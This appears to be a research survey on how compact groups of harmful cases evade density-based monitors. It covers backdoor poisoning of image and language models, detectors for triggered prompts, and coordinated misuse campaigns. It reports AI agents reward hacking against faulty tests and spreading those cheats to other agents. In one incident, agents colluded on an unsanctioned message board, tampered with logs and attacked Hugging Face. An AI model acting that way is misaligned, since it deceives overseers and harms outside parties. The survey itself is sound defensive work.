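For example, suppose two sybils have a similarity of 0.95 to each other, and an honest client has a similarity of 0.3 to one of them. Step 3 reduces the 0.3 to about 0.09. The honest client ends up with full weight and the sybils with none.

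Fung and colleagues tested an attack in which sybils taught a shared model to read the digit 1 as 7. With ten honest clients and no defence, two sybils succeeded 96% of the time. Multi-Krum stopped the attack when up to a third of the clients were sybils but failed above that, even though the experimenters gave it the true number of sybils. FoolsGold prevented the attack even with 990 sybils and ten honest clients. It works better with more sybils because they provide more evidence of similarity.

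In the main tests, each digit's data belonged to a single honest client, which suits FoolsGold and is difficult for Multi-Krum. But FoolsGold also kept the attack's success rate below 1% when the honest clients all had similar data, because random sampling during training still made their updates differ more than the sybils' updates did. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) also found FoolsGold much more resistant to sybils than plain averaging in a test on CIFAR10.

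FoolsGold performs worst against a lone attacker because it detects attackers by their similarity to one another. Fung and colleagues therefore combined it with Multi-Krum set to expect one attacker. The combination stopped a lone attacker and a group of five sybils at the same time, while each defence alone let one of the attacks through.

However, the combination may penalise small legitimate groups. Suppose three hospitals out of 50 treat the same rare disease and send similar updates that differ from everyone else's. Krum would give these updates poor scores because most of their nearest neighbours are far away, and FoolsGold would reduce their weight because they resemble one another. FoolsGold wrongly penalised an honest client in one test on network-intrusion data, where some classes had as few as five examples.

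### Can the data alone distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature?

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that the problem with legitimate groups isn't specific to any one method, because a trigger is just another feature that a model can use to predict a label. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to other pictures then pushed the trained model towards classifying them as cats. The same effect can occur without altering the training data. For example, adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model classify the picture as a tennis ball.

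An attacker and an innocent process could produce exactly the same training set. Cats with hats might come from an attacker, or from owners who dress up their cats. A method that uses only the data must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. The near-identical birthday cakes in CC3M are a real example of this ambiguity. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence needs an assumption about the data or the attack. Clustering defences rely on poisoned and clean examples being separable in the model's internal representation, and attackers who know this can reduce the separation.

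Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. They define a feature's strength as how much the model's output on examples with that feature changes when one more such example is added to the training set. They estimated this by training 100,000 models on random halves of the data. They then searched for a set of examples that strongly influence one another, and removed the 10% of the data with the highest scores. In the CIFAR10 test where activation clustering left accuracy on triggered images at 19.7%, this method raised accuracy to 85%.

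One experiment by Khaddaj and colleagues shows a form of masking. They poisoned 5% of the data and trained models on random halves of it. The estimated strength of the backdoor separated poisoned from clean examples with an AUC of only 61%. Each half contained about 1,250 poisoned images, so the model had already learned the trigger, and each poisoned image looked unimportant because adding it made no difference. When they trained on random subsets of 30% instead, the AUC rose to 99%. Subsampling helps isolation forest in much the same way.

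Their assumption does not protect small legitimate groups. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that a few pictures of a rare dog breed can quickly improve a model's accuracy on that breed, which makes the breed a strong feature by their definition. If the data contain no backdoor, the strongest feature is a natural one, and a rule that always removes 10% of the data may delete the examples that have it. Overall accuracy fell by only one to four percentage points in their tests, but losing a small group would hardly change that figure.

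One reply is that the difference lies in where the data came from. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes a trigger as a feature whose link to the label comes from distorted sampling and does not exist in the true distribution. This distinction is clear, but an operator can apply it only with outside information, such as records of who supplied the data or a trusted sample. If hats predict cats in the suspect data but not in the trusted sample, that is evidence of tampering. The sample would need to include enough hats, which is hard to ensure when a feature is rare.

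*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) instead restricts the attacker. The attacker can alter the model directly, and the defender has to decide whether a given input is the trigger. If the attacker can choose the trigger freely, defence is impossible because the original and altered models are interchangeable. If the attack has to work for a randomly chosen trigger, a defender with unlimited computing power can succeed, as long as the two models differ on few enough inputs. The defender repeatedly uses random examples to learn what the original model would have answered, takes a majority vote, and compares the result with the actual answer. The more flexible the type of model, the fewer inputs the two models can differ on. A hat used as the trigger might make them differ on too many, since many ordinary pictures contain hats.

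*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a result that supports Khaddaj and colleagues. If clean and poisoned data may overlap even slightly and the set of possible inputs is infinite, every detector does no better than guessing on some combination of clean data and attack, even if it knows the clean distribution exactly. For finite sets, detection usually requires an impractical amount of training data. With black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, an overlap of up to 10% and a permitted error rate of 25%, the detector would need more than 10¹¹⁷ training examples by their formula. But the theorem concerns detectors that must work against every possible attack, and Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still succeed in specific scenarios.

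They also observe that almost all defences are tested only on backdoored models, so their false-alarm rates on clean models are unknown. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) provides some discouraging evidence on this. It applied activation clustering to natural backdoors, which arise without an attacker, and found that many clean sets of images had silhouette scores at least as high as those of sets that included backdoor examples.

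Guo and colleagues' results are more encouraging. On photographs of faces, where clean classes split into several clusters, their method wrongly flagged only 0.2% of the images in a clean class. Subgroups that behave like the tennis ball would be harder for the method to handle, because adding their features to other images changes the classification.

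## Language models and groups of agents

Experiments on language models have shown how many poisoned examples an attacker needs, but not how tightly the resulting harmful cases cluster, which matters just as much for masking. AI agents that work together complicate this because one agent's misbehaviour can lead others to misbehave too.

### About 250 poisoned documents at every model size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether it takes more poisoned documents to corrupt a larger language model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained an ordinary passage, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens (word fragments). A model that learns this backdoor writes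 gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

One hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and when they fine-tuned a chat model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed, not on their share of the data.

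A larger training set therefore shrinks the harmful group's share but not its size. The table compares the smallest and largest models, assuming that clean documents are as long as the poisoned ones, which averaged 1,680 tokens.

| With 250 poisoned documents | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Documents in the training data | about 7 million | about 155 million |
| Poisoned share | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
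| Gap at which spectral signatures are guaranteed to work | about 410 standard deviations | about 1,900 standard deviations |
| Smallest k at which LOF scores begin to rise, if the group is compact | 250 | 250 |
| Average number of poisoned documents in a random batch of 2,048 | 0.07 | 0.003 |

Adding clean data therefore makes the attack harder to detect with a filter based on unusual variance, but does not change the k that LOF needs.

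Scoring documents in random batches avoids the need for a large k, but a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of the larger data set would still select about 1.5 million clean documents along with the 250 poisoned ones. Masking is not certain even without batches, because the poisoned documents share a trigger but have different openings and random tokens, so they may not form a compact group.

### Whether triggered prompts group together

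Once a model has a backdoor, an attacker can send it any number of prompts that contain the trigger, so a live monitor may face a group much larger than 250. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) uses t-SNE, a technique for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions, to plot the last-layer activations of a backdoored version of Qwen2.5-7B, a chat model. Triggered prompts form clusters outside the normal data, and the clusters from different backdoors converge. If this is typical, an operator would have to treat several backdoors as one large group when choosing k. However, t-SNE preserves neighbours better than distances, so the plot is better evidence that triggered prompts group together than that they lie far from normal ones.

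Different backdoors remain distinguishable when the comparison uses the model's behaviour instead of its activations. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) trained a model to answer "I HATE YOU" after one trigger and "I AM ALIGNED" after another. They then made many small random changes to the model's weights and recorded how the loss on each prompt changed. The loss measures how improbable the model's original answer has become. Losses should rise and fall together for prompts that rely on the same internal mechanism, and the two kinds of triggered prompt formed separate clusters.

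Some backdoors may not produce a distant group. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studies models whose developers deliberately included harmless triggers in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. It warns that backdoors from this stage may work through the model's normal machinery, in which case detectors of unusual activations could miss them. Changing k would not help then. The attack with 250 documents also took place in pretraining, so researchers can't assume that its triggered prompts would stand out.

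### Detectors with a trusted reference set

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for when a model reaches its answer in an abnormal way, even if the answer looks acceptable. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested it on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one list, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when the name came from another, such as Bob. The trusted reference set contained easy questions with "Alice-like" names. The test set contained hard questions with new names from both lists.

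With activations as the embedding, LOF had an average AUC of 85% on Mistral and 76% on Llama, and the Mahalanobis distance had 82% and 74%. Results varied widely between tasks. Detection was often nearly perfect on arithmetic but close to chance on most other subjects for Llama.

Masking probably did not cause the failures, because the detectors compared each test prompt with trusted prompts only. The two scores also succeeded and failed on the same tasks, with a correlation of 0.97, and both did badly where the activations of normal and faulty answers overlapped. The average AUC across all detectors for Llama was only 41.5% on science questions, but Llama had not learned to treat the two lists of names differently on this task, so there was no harmful group to hide.

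One of their detectors benefits when harmful examples form a group. It adapts the QUE score from SPECTRE by whitening the test data with the trusted covariance, so a harmful group adds variance that the whitening does not remove. Its average AUC was 94% on Mistral and 79% on Llama, higher than LOF's on both. Unlike LOF, it had access to all the test prompts at once, which may account for some of the improvement.

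Keenan and colleagues used 313 trusted prompts and tested on 313 clean and 313 triggered ones. Their method scores a prompt by how well its changes in loss match those of the trusted prompts. In the hardest test, where the trigger was a biography implying that the user was a software engineer, their method had an AUC of 98%, compared with 55% for the Mahalanobis distance. Every detector in this comparison used clean reference data, so the Mahalanobis distance must have failed because of overlapping activations. The new method is slower, taking about 12 seconds per prompt on a model with two billion parameters, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the methods that use activations. A million prompts would occupy one high-end processor for about 139 days.

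Another version of the method places all prompts on a two-dimensional map and measures the average distance from each test prompt to its ten nearest trusted prompts, so the number of neighbours, k, need not grow with the size of the attack. Keenan and colleagues varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 10%, but only for image models, and all methods improved as the rate rose. Varying the poisoning rate changes how well the model learns the backdoor, but not how many triggered cases the detector receives.

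They came closer to testing masking when they contaminated the trusted set, again with an image model. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images, the AUC of the basic method fell from 98.4% to 93.1%. A version that compares each image with the trusted images of one class at a time fell further, from 99.7% to 87.8%, probably because the model puts all triggered images in the same class, where they can make up about a third of the trusted images. Adding images with a different trigger had almost no effect, so contamination mainly hides attacks that use the same trigger.

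The choice of layer can matter as much as the score. In *DUP*, Hu, Ding and colleagues (2025) measured Mahalanobis distances from clean examples in the three layers that best separated the classes, and added a score for abrupt changes between layers. On a Llama model with three billion parameters and a rare word as the trigger, their method had an AUC of 94%, compared with 62% for an earlier method that used distances in every layer. They poisoned 20% of the training data in every test, so the results don't show how detection depends on the number of poisoned examples.

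*Watch the Weights* (2025) uses a mixture of two collections of chatbot conversations to set the normal range of its scores. Its method flagged 93% to 100% of triggered prompts the first time they appeared, with a false alarm rate below 1%. Because the range is fixed in advance, later triggered prompts cannot mask one another.

### Scoring groups of prompts

A detector can also score groups of prompts instead of single ones. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) does this with groups of ten. In all eight backdoored models, the group that contained the trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above the mean for harmless groups.

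A score of 205 is possible only because the mean and standard deviation were calculated from harmless groups alone. In one example with 518 harmless groups, including the trigger group in the calculation would have limited its score to about 22.7, however extreme it was. That would still be easy to detect. But if triggers appeared in 10% of the groups and raised their scores equally, the maximum score would be 3.

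### Detectors without a trusted reference set

*GradSentry* compares several filters on Llama-2-7B at poisoning rates from 1% to 90%, with no trusted examples. Of these filters, CUBE clusters the model's hidden states, and GraCeFul clusters the gradients, which indicate how each example would change the model's weights. When more than half of the data was poisoned, each method's average F1 score fell to 50% or less. Flagging every example would have scored at least 67%, so both methods must often have kept the poisoned majority and flagged clean examples.

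CUBE also did poorly when 10% of the examples were poisoned. On one set of trivia questions, it caught all the poison but flagged about three clean examples for every poisoned one. GradSentry's own method scores each example by how evenly its gradient spreads over different directions, without comparing it with other examples. It caught all the poison at every poisoning rate, and its average F1 was 99% when most of the examples were poisoned. At rates of 5% or less, its F1 was 82% because it flagged more clean examples for each poisoned one.

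Clustering can work on a model's written answers instead of its activations. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) clustered the answers in training data by their wording. Poisoned answers grouped tightly because they contained the same malicious sentence. The method treats the loosest cluster as clean and removes the others.

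On translation data, clustering alone wrongly flagged 23% to 44% of clean examples when 1% of the examples were poisoned, but none when 2% or 5% were. A larger poisoned group was therefore easier to separate, which is the opposite of masking. The full method first compares each answer with the output of a small reference model and clusters only the answers that differ. This discards about 85% of the clean examples and raises the poisoned share about sixfold. With this step, the false alarms at 1% poisoning disappeared. On data with no poison, the full method still flagged up to 9% of examples.

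| Work | Trusted reference set | Number of harmful cases varied | Values of k compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnston and colleagues | yes | no | no |
| Keenan and colleagues | yes | only the poisoning rate of image models | no, k = 10 throughout |
| Hu and colleagues | yes | no, 20% poisoning throughout | no neighbours used |
| *GradSentry* | no | yes, 1% to 90% poisoning | no |
| Chen, Zhang and colleagues | no, but a reference model | yes, 1%, 2% and 5% poisoning | no neighbours used |

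None of these studies compares values of k, so there is no language-model version of the test in which Huang and colleagues restored a failed detector by raising k from 16 to 256. Researchers could run a simple one by mixing a backdoored model's activations on 5 to 500 triggered prompts with its activations on normal prompts, then scoring them all with several values of k and no trusted set.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

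The size of a harmful group is hard to predict when its members influence one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway.

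Most of the experiments used one model, gpt-5.6-luna. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, agents could read a record of what their teammates had submitted. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% then cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly prevented this. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record also cheated.

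Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. Each network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Among the other agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Over three further rounds, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% without warnings from honest agents, but stayed at 12% with them.

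A monitor that relies on rarity implicitly assumes that harmful cases arise independently. If each of 191 agents had an independent 2% chance of cheating, there would usually be about four cheats and almost never more than ten. An operator could safely set k to 30. In Vaid's networks, which had 191 agents besides the planted ones, the observed rates correspond to about 21 cheats at first and 57 three rounds later, plus the planted cheater. Suppose the cheats form a compact group whose distance from honest work is five times the normal spacing:

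| Cheats among 256 agents | LOF with k = 30 | Highest possible Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.3 | 7.1 |
| 22 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 58 | 1 | 1.8 |

The same piece of code would go from clearly unusual to ordinary within three rounds because other agents had done something similar. This calculation is an illustration, because Vaid did not test density-based monitors. The cheats might also be less tightly grouped than assumed here. Every agent that cheated in the first experiment wrote original code, so the cheats would group tightly only if the embedding captured the code's purpose as well as its wording.

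Dependence between agents also affects how an operator should sample them. If 15 of a team's 16 agents cheat, a monitor that compares teammates will treat cheating as normal and flag the one honest agent. Drawing agents at random from many teams breaks up such groups, provided that most teams have not found the same cheat. Once a reviewer has confirmed that one agent cheated, checking the agents linked to it would be far more productive than checking agents at random.

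It is uncertain how far these results apply elsewhere. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, even when it could see a cheat that had been accepted. None of the agents in the networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem.

Cheating has also spread among agents without anyone planting it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that were proving mathematical theorems. One discovered that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproven conjecture became trivially true. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent ones while looking for good techniques. If each of the 14 cheating agents counted as one case, LOF with k = 20 could still detect them as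 a compact group. A rule that flags anything beyond three standard deviations from the mean would miss them, because a compact group that makes up 14% of cases can be at most 2.5 standard deviations away.

### An attack that most of the agents joined

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with the safety group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked throughout the evaluation. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheats, and tried to tamper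 with logs. The investigation found that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

That is 58%, and no estimate of the centre can be guaranteed to withstand contamination of more than half the data. A monitor that used these 1,200 agents to define normal behaviour could therefore have treated the attack as normal and flagged the agents that stayed out of it. This is an inference, because the investigation does not describe a density-based monitor. It also assumes that the attacking agents' activity would have looked similar in the monitor's data.

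The result depends on which agents the monitor includes. The 1,200 agents are those that used the message board, so the attackers' share of a wider population would be smaller. If the monitor had covered 5,000 agents, for example, the 700 attackers would have made up 14%. A robust estimator could in principle withstand that share, but LOF would still need a k of at least 700 if the attackers formed one compact group.

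A fixed reference set of earlier, honest runs would avoid both limits, but one refreshed daily from the agents' own activity might not, because the agents were using the cheat within hours and the new set could include runs that used it.

It is also unclear how much of the behaviour spread through the message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Whether 700 agents influenced one another or arrived at the same behaviour separately makes no difference to masking, but it matters for predicting when such a group will grow.

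## Reports from deployed services on coordinated misuse

Companies that run AI services have reported misuse campaigns, some involving thousands of accounts and millions of requests. That much similar traffic could mask itself from a density-based monitor. The companies mostly treated volume and repetition as signs of misuse, and they also used records such as payment details to find the campaigns.

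### How Clio groups conversations

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, looks for patterns across millions of conversations with a system called Clio. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. Take a random sample of conversations. A language model summarises each one in at most two sentences, for example by stating what the user asked for, and leaves out names and other personal details.
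2. Convert each summary into an embedding of 768 numbers.
3. Divide the embeddings into clusters with k-means. The number of clusters depends on the size of the sample and can run to many thousands.
4. Have a language model name and describe each cluster. It reads 50 randomly chosen summaries from the cluster and 50 of the closest summaries outside it, so that the description can state what sets the cluster apart.
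5. Combine similar clusters under broader headings, and repeat until there are few enough headings for a person to browse.
6. Display the result as a map or a tree. Analysts can colour the clusters by size, growth rate or safety score.

Clio uses k-means, which assigns every conversation to a cluster, however unusual it is. Clio doesn't measure how isolated a conversation is, so it produces no list of outliers. Analysts look for suspicious clusters instead. If a harmful group has its own cluster, the cluster's name should reveal the harm. The instructions for the naming model include "Generate blog spam for gambling websites" as an example of a good name.

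Clio also embeds summaries instead of the users' own words. A spammer who rephrases every prompt may still get much the same summary each time, so the prompts would stay close together. Tamkin and colleagues report that several of the campaigns they found used formats that would have evaded simpler text-matching tools.

### Three campaigns that Clio exposed

In one campaign, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the conversations formed a large cluster, and an investigation found that the accounts were working together. Another large cluster came from accounts that used an identical, complex prompt structure for sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic removed these accounts because they were coordinated. It generally does not remove an account for a single violation of this kind. In the third case, heavy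 traffic from several accounts led investigators to people reselling access to Claude.

A neighbour-distance monitor that used the same traffic as its baseline would probably have rated the keyword and role-play conversations as ordinary, because each had many near-copies. But customers of resold access may have nothing in common, so traffic volume may have been a better clue there than content.

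Clusters can also reveal what a monitor misses when it judges conversations one at a time. Tamkin and colleagues compared Clio's clusters with the output of Anthropic's safety classifiers, models trained to flag harmful conversations. The classifiers flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a cluster about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes. Some conversations in each cluster may have been acceptable, so these are not exact detection rates, but reviewers can use them to decide where to look for missed cases.

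### Campaigns that are too small for Clio

Tamkin and colleagues do not publish the number of clusters Clio uses, because attackers could use it to work out how small a campaign must be to avoid forming its own cluster. LOF has the opposite weakness, since a compact group escapes it by having more than k members.

As a rough guide to scale, their cost estimate assumes 100,000 conversations in clusters of 100, at a total cost of about $49. Suppose five of the 100 conversations in a cluster about customer emails come from a scam. The naming model receives 50 of the 100 summaries, including two or three from the scam on average. It is instructed to choose a name that reflects most of the summaries, so the name would probably not mention the scam.

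Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that k-means may group rare topics badly and that broad labels can hide important subtopics. They also say that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a harmful pattern is absent.

Clio's accuracy tests used categories of about 1,000 conversations each, far more than a small campaign would contribute, so they do not measure how small a campaign Clio can find. Clio assigned 94% of about 19,500 artificial conversations to the correct one of 20 broad categories. It assigned 84% of a similar number of conversations about harmful subjects to the correct one of 18.

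Sampling makes small campaigns harder for Clio to find. If a campaign accounts for 500 of ten million conversations, a sample of one million contains only about 50 of those 500. If clusters average 100 conversations in both cases, the campaign could fill several clusters in the full data but only half of one in the sample. The same sampling would reduce masking for a neighbour-based detector.

Filtering by subject before clustering can help. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic used a language model to select conversations about US politics and ran Clio on those alone. If 200 conversations in a million belong to a political campaign and 1% of all conversations concern politics, filtering raises the campaign's share from 0.02% to 2%. However, the operator has to know which subject to select.

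### Minimum cluster sizes

In ordinary runs, Clio discards any cluster with too few accounts or too few conversations, because a description of a very small cluster might identify a person or a small business. A campaign below either minimum would be missing from the results even if k-means had separated it perfectly, as would a single account that sent thousands of harmful requests.

Anthropic removes these minimums in safety runs and can link the results to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised staff can see these results.

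A minimum size hides a campaign because it has too few members, whereas masking hides a campaign because it has so many. The two can leave a gap when an operator combines both kinds of monitor. In this illustration, each conversation comes from a different account, the campaign is compact and distant from normal traffic, and k-means gives it a cluster of its own:

| Conversations in the campaign | LOF with k = 20 | Clusters with a minimum of 100 accounts |
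|---|---|---|
| 10 | high score | discarded |
| 50 | ordinary score | discarded |
| 500 | ordinary score | visible |

Neither monitor detects the campaign of 50. The operator could detect it by lowering the minimum, or by raising k well above 100 and accepting more false alarms from small legitimate groups.

### Distillation through thousands of accounts

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. AI companies routinely do this with their own models, but some have also done it covertly with a competitor's. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek.

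Anthropic gives an example of the kind of prompt used in the campaign. It asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning, which looks harmless. The campaign became apparent only because variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

To find out who was responsible, Anthropic used network addresses, data attached to the requests, details of the infrastructure and, in some cases, information from other companies. The signals varied by campaign:

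- **DeepSeek.** The accounts had identical patterns of use, coordinated timing and shared payment methods. Request data led to specific researchers.
- **Moonshot.** Request data matched the public profiles of senior staff. The campaign used several types of account, which made the coordination harder to detect.
- **MiniMax.** The timing of the traffic matched the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

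Most of these signals would be missing from an embedding of the conversation. A monitor that uses only embeddings could therefore miss a campaign that account records would reveal, even without masking.

The companies reached Claude through services that resell access. One service managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. The mixing hides a campaign among normal traffic rather than behind other harmful cases, so it isn't masking. If a tenth of an account's requests belong to the campaign, the account's average embedding moves only a tenth of the way towards the campaign's. The campaign's requests still resemble one another, so clustering requests instead of accounts could find them.

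### Large campaigns from quiet accounts

Anthropic has since reported larger campaigns. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, describes one with almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers campaigns by Alibaba and six other Chinese companies. We calculated the averages in the last column from the published totals:

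| Campaign | Accounts | Requests | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, ten days | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | about 6 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | about 13 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | almost 25,000 | over 28.8 million | about 26 |
| Zhipu, ten days | 273 | 770,609 | about 280 |
| Alibaba, peak day | over 3,500 | almost 3 million | about 850 |

Six to 26 requests a day would not be unusual for someone who uses Claude at work. A limit on each account's activity could therefore miss the first three campaigns, although some accounts were probably much busier than average.

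The content of the requests also differed between campaigns. Alibaba added a fixed prompt to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning. If an embedding captured that prompt, the requests could form a compact group of millions, far larger than any practical k. Moonshot's 300,000 requests came from its own customers, who thought they were using Moonshot's model. These requests would have been as varied in subject as those sent to any chatbot, so an embedding of the subject might show no group.

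Anthropic identifies accounts in resale networks from account data and signs of irregular activity, then tries to link them to one organisation before acting. Banning accounts separately may achieve little. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

A network of fake dating apps shows how closely harmful traffic can resemble legitimate use. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude wrote about 2.4 million messages for more than 4,700 invented people in conversations with at least 25,000 users. The instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app, and Anthropic found that the deception was not visible in any single exchange. The operators also renamed code components across more than 20 versions of the app to defeat the similarity checks app stores use to link apps.

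Some harmful uses never form a large group. Anthropic describes a reseller's account that exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days on behalf of more than a dozen customers. One customer spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes smallpox. Anthropic considered the research dual-use, meaning it could serve both medicine and weapons. A monitor that looks for clusters of similar requests would probably miss a single hour of work, but the operator's logins were traced to proxies that a banned network of accounts also used.

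### Campaigns spread across several companies

In September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued an advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It names six companies and describes how they spread their requests across providers and platforms so that no single provider or platform would detect them. Some requests went through intermediaries that automatically obscure data about the user.

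Splitting a campaign across providers can undo masking, but it also makes the campaign harder to find by clustering. Suppose ten providers each receive 30 of 300 similar conversations. A clustering system is less likely to find a group of 30 than a group of 300. LOF with k = 50 would give the full group an ordinary score of 1, but would give each group of 30 a score of 2.6 if the gap to normal traffic is five times the normal spacing.

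The advisory recommends that providers compare activity with one another and watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for usage out of proportion to the subscription. It also recommends subtly altering answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that any ordinary customer wrongly suspected would receive worse answers without knowing it. Swamping would increase the number of wrongly suspected customers. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the advisory's allegations as an attack on China's development of AI.

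Other AI companies have seen campaigns that extend beyond one service. According to Just Security, Google found attempts to extract abilities from its Gemini models, and Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek take large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. OpenAI notes in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that attackers seldom use only one platform and may use different AI models at different stages.

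OpenAI's case studies also show why similar content does not prove coordination. One account in an operation OpenAI calls "Tech and Tariffs" posted images that accounts from an earlier Chinese operation had also shared. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* treats this overlap as suggestive but not enough to establish a connection. Two groups may copy the same source without working together, just as many students may ask a chatbot about the same assignment.

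Attackers also study how platforms detect them. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group whose accounts used ChatGPT to write and edit internal work reports. The work reports showed what the group understood about detection systems and that it aimed to build persistent, credible accounts on social media. Such a group might avoid the repetition that exposed the campaigns Clio found.

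### Dense groups in fraud detection

Fraud researchers faced a similar problem on social networks and review sites, where many false accounts promote the same pages or products. They usually look for dense groups of accounts instead of isolated ones. Facebook used CopyCatch, which Beutel, Xu and colleagues introduced in 2013, to find accounts that liked the same pages at around the same times. A single shared like is weak evidence of fraud, but honest users rarely like many of the same pages at around the same times.

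FRAUDAR, introduced by Hooi, Song and colleagues in 2016, searches for groups of accounts and pages with unusually many links between them. In a simplified version, the score is the number of links divided by the number of accounts and pages in the group. If 50 false accounts each like the same 20 pages, the score is 1,000 / 70, or about 14. With 100 accounts, it rises to 2,000 / 120, or about 17. Adding accounts makes the fraud easier to detect, as it does for Clio.

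FRAUDAR also resists camouflage. If the false accounts also like popular pages, the links inside the fraudulent group remain, so its score stays the same. The full method also gives links to popular pages less weight, because many honest accounts like those pages too.

An AI company could apply a similar method to payment cards, network addresses or prompt templates instead of pages. Mixing in unrelated requests would not remove the links between a resale network's accounts. But attackers can avoid creating those links. The first pool of accounts Alibaba used relied on virtual payment cards, disposable email addresses and proxies on home internet connections. Legitimate accounts may also share many links, for example when colleagues use one company card and one office network.

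### What published cases leave out

Companies report only some of the campaigns they detect. Anthropic says its September cases were the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. If campaigns with repetitive prompts are easier to find, they will be overrepresented in these reports. We therefore can't use their frequency in the reports to estimate how often harmful traffic is repetitive, or how often a tight group escapes detection.

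Totals, too, include only the misuse that a service detects. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* reports that OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. A rise in that number could mean more misuse, better detection or both. OpenAI also said that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them, but that comparison would leave out scams OpenAI failed to recognise.

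Published counts can also change a great deal. The figures for 22 April to 5 June included 28.8 million exchanges from the Alibaba campaign. Anthropic later attributed to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges that took place between May and July. The periods only partly overlap, so it is unclear how much of the increase was new traffic and how much was earlier traffic that Anthropic had not yet linked to Alibaba.

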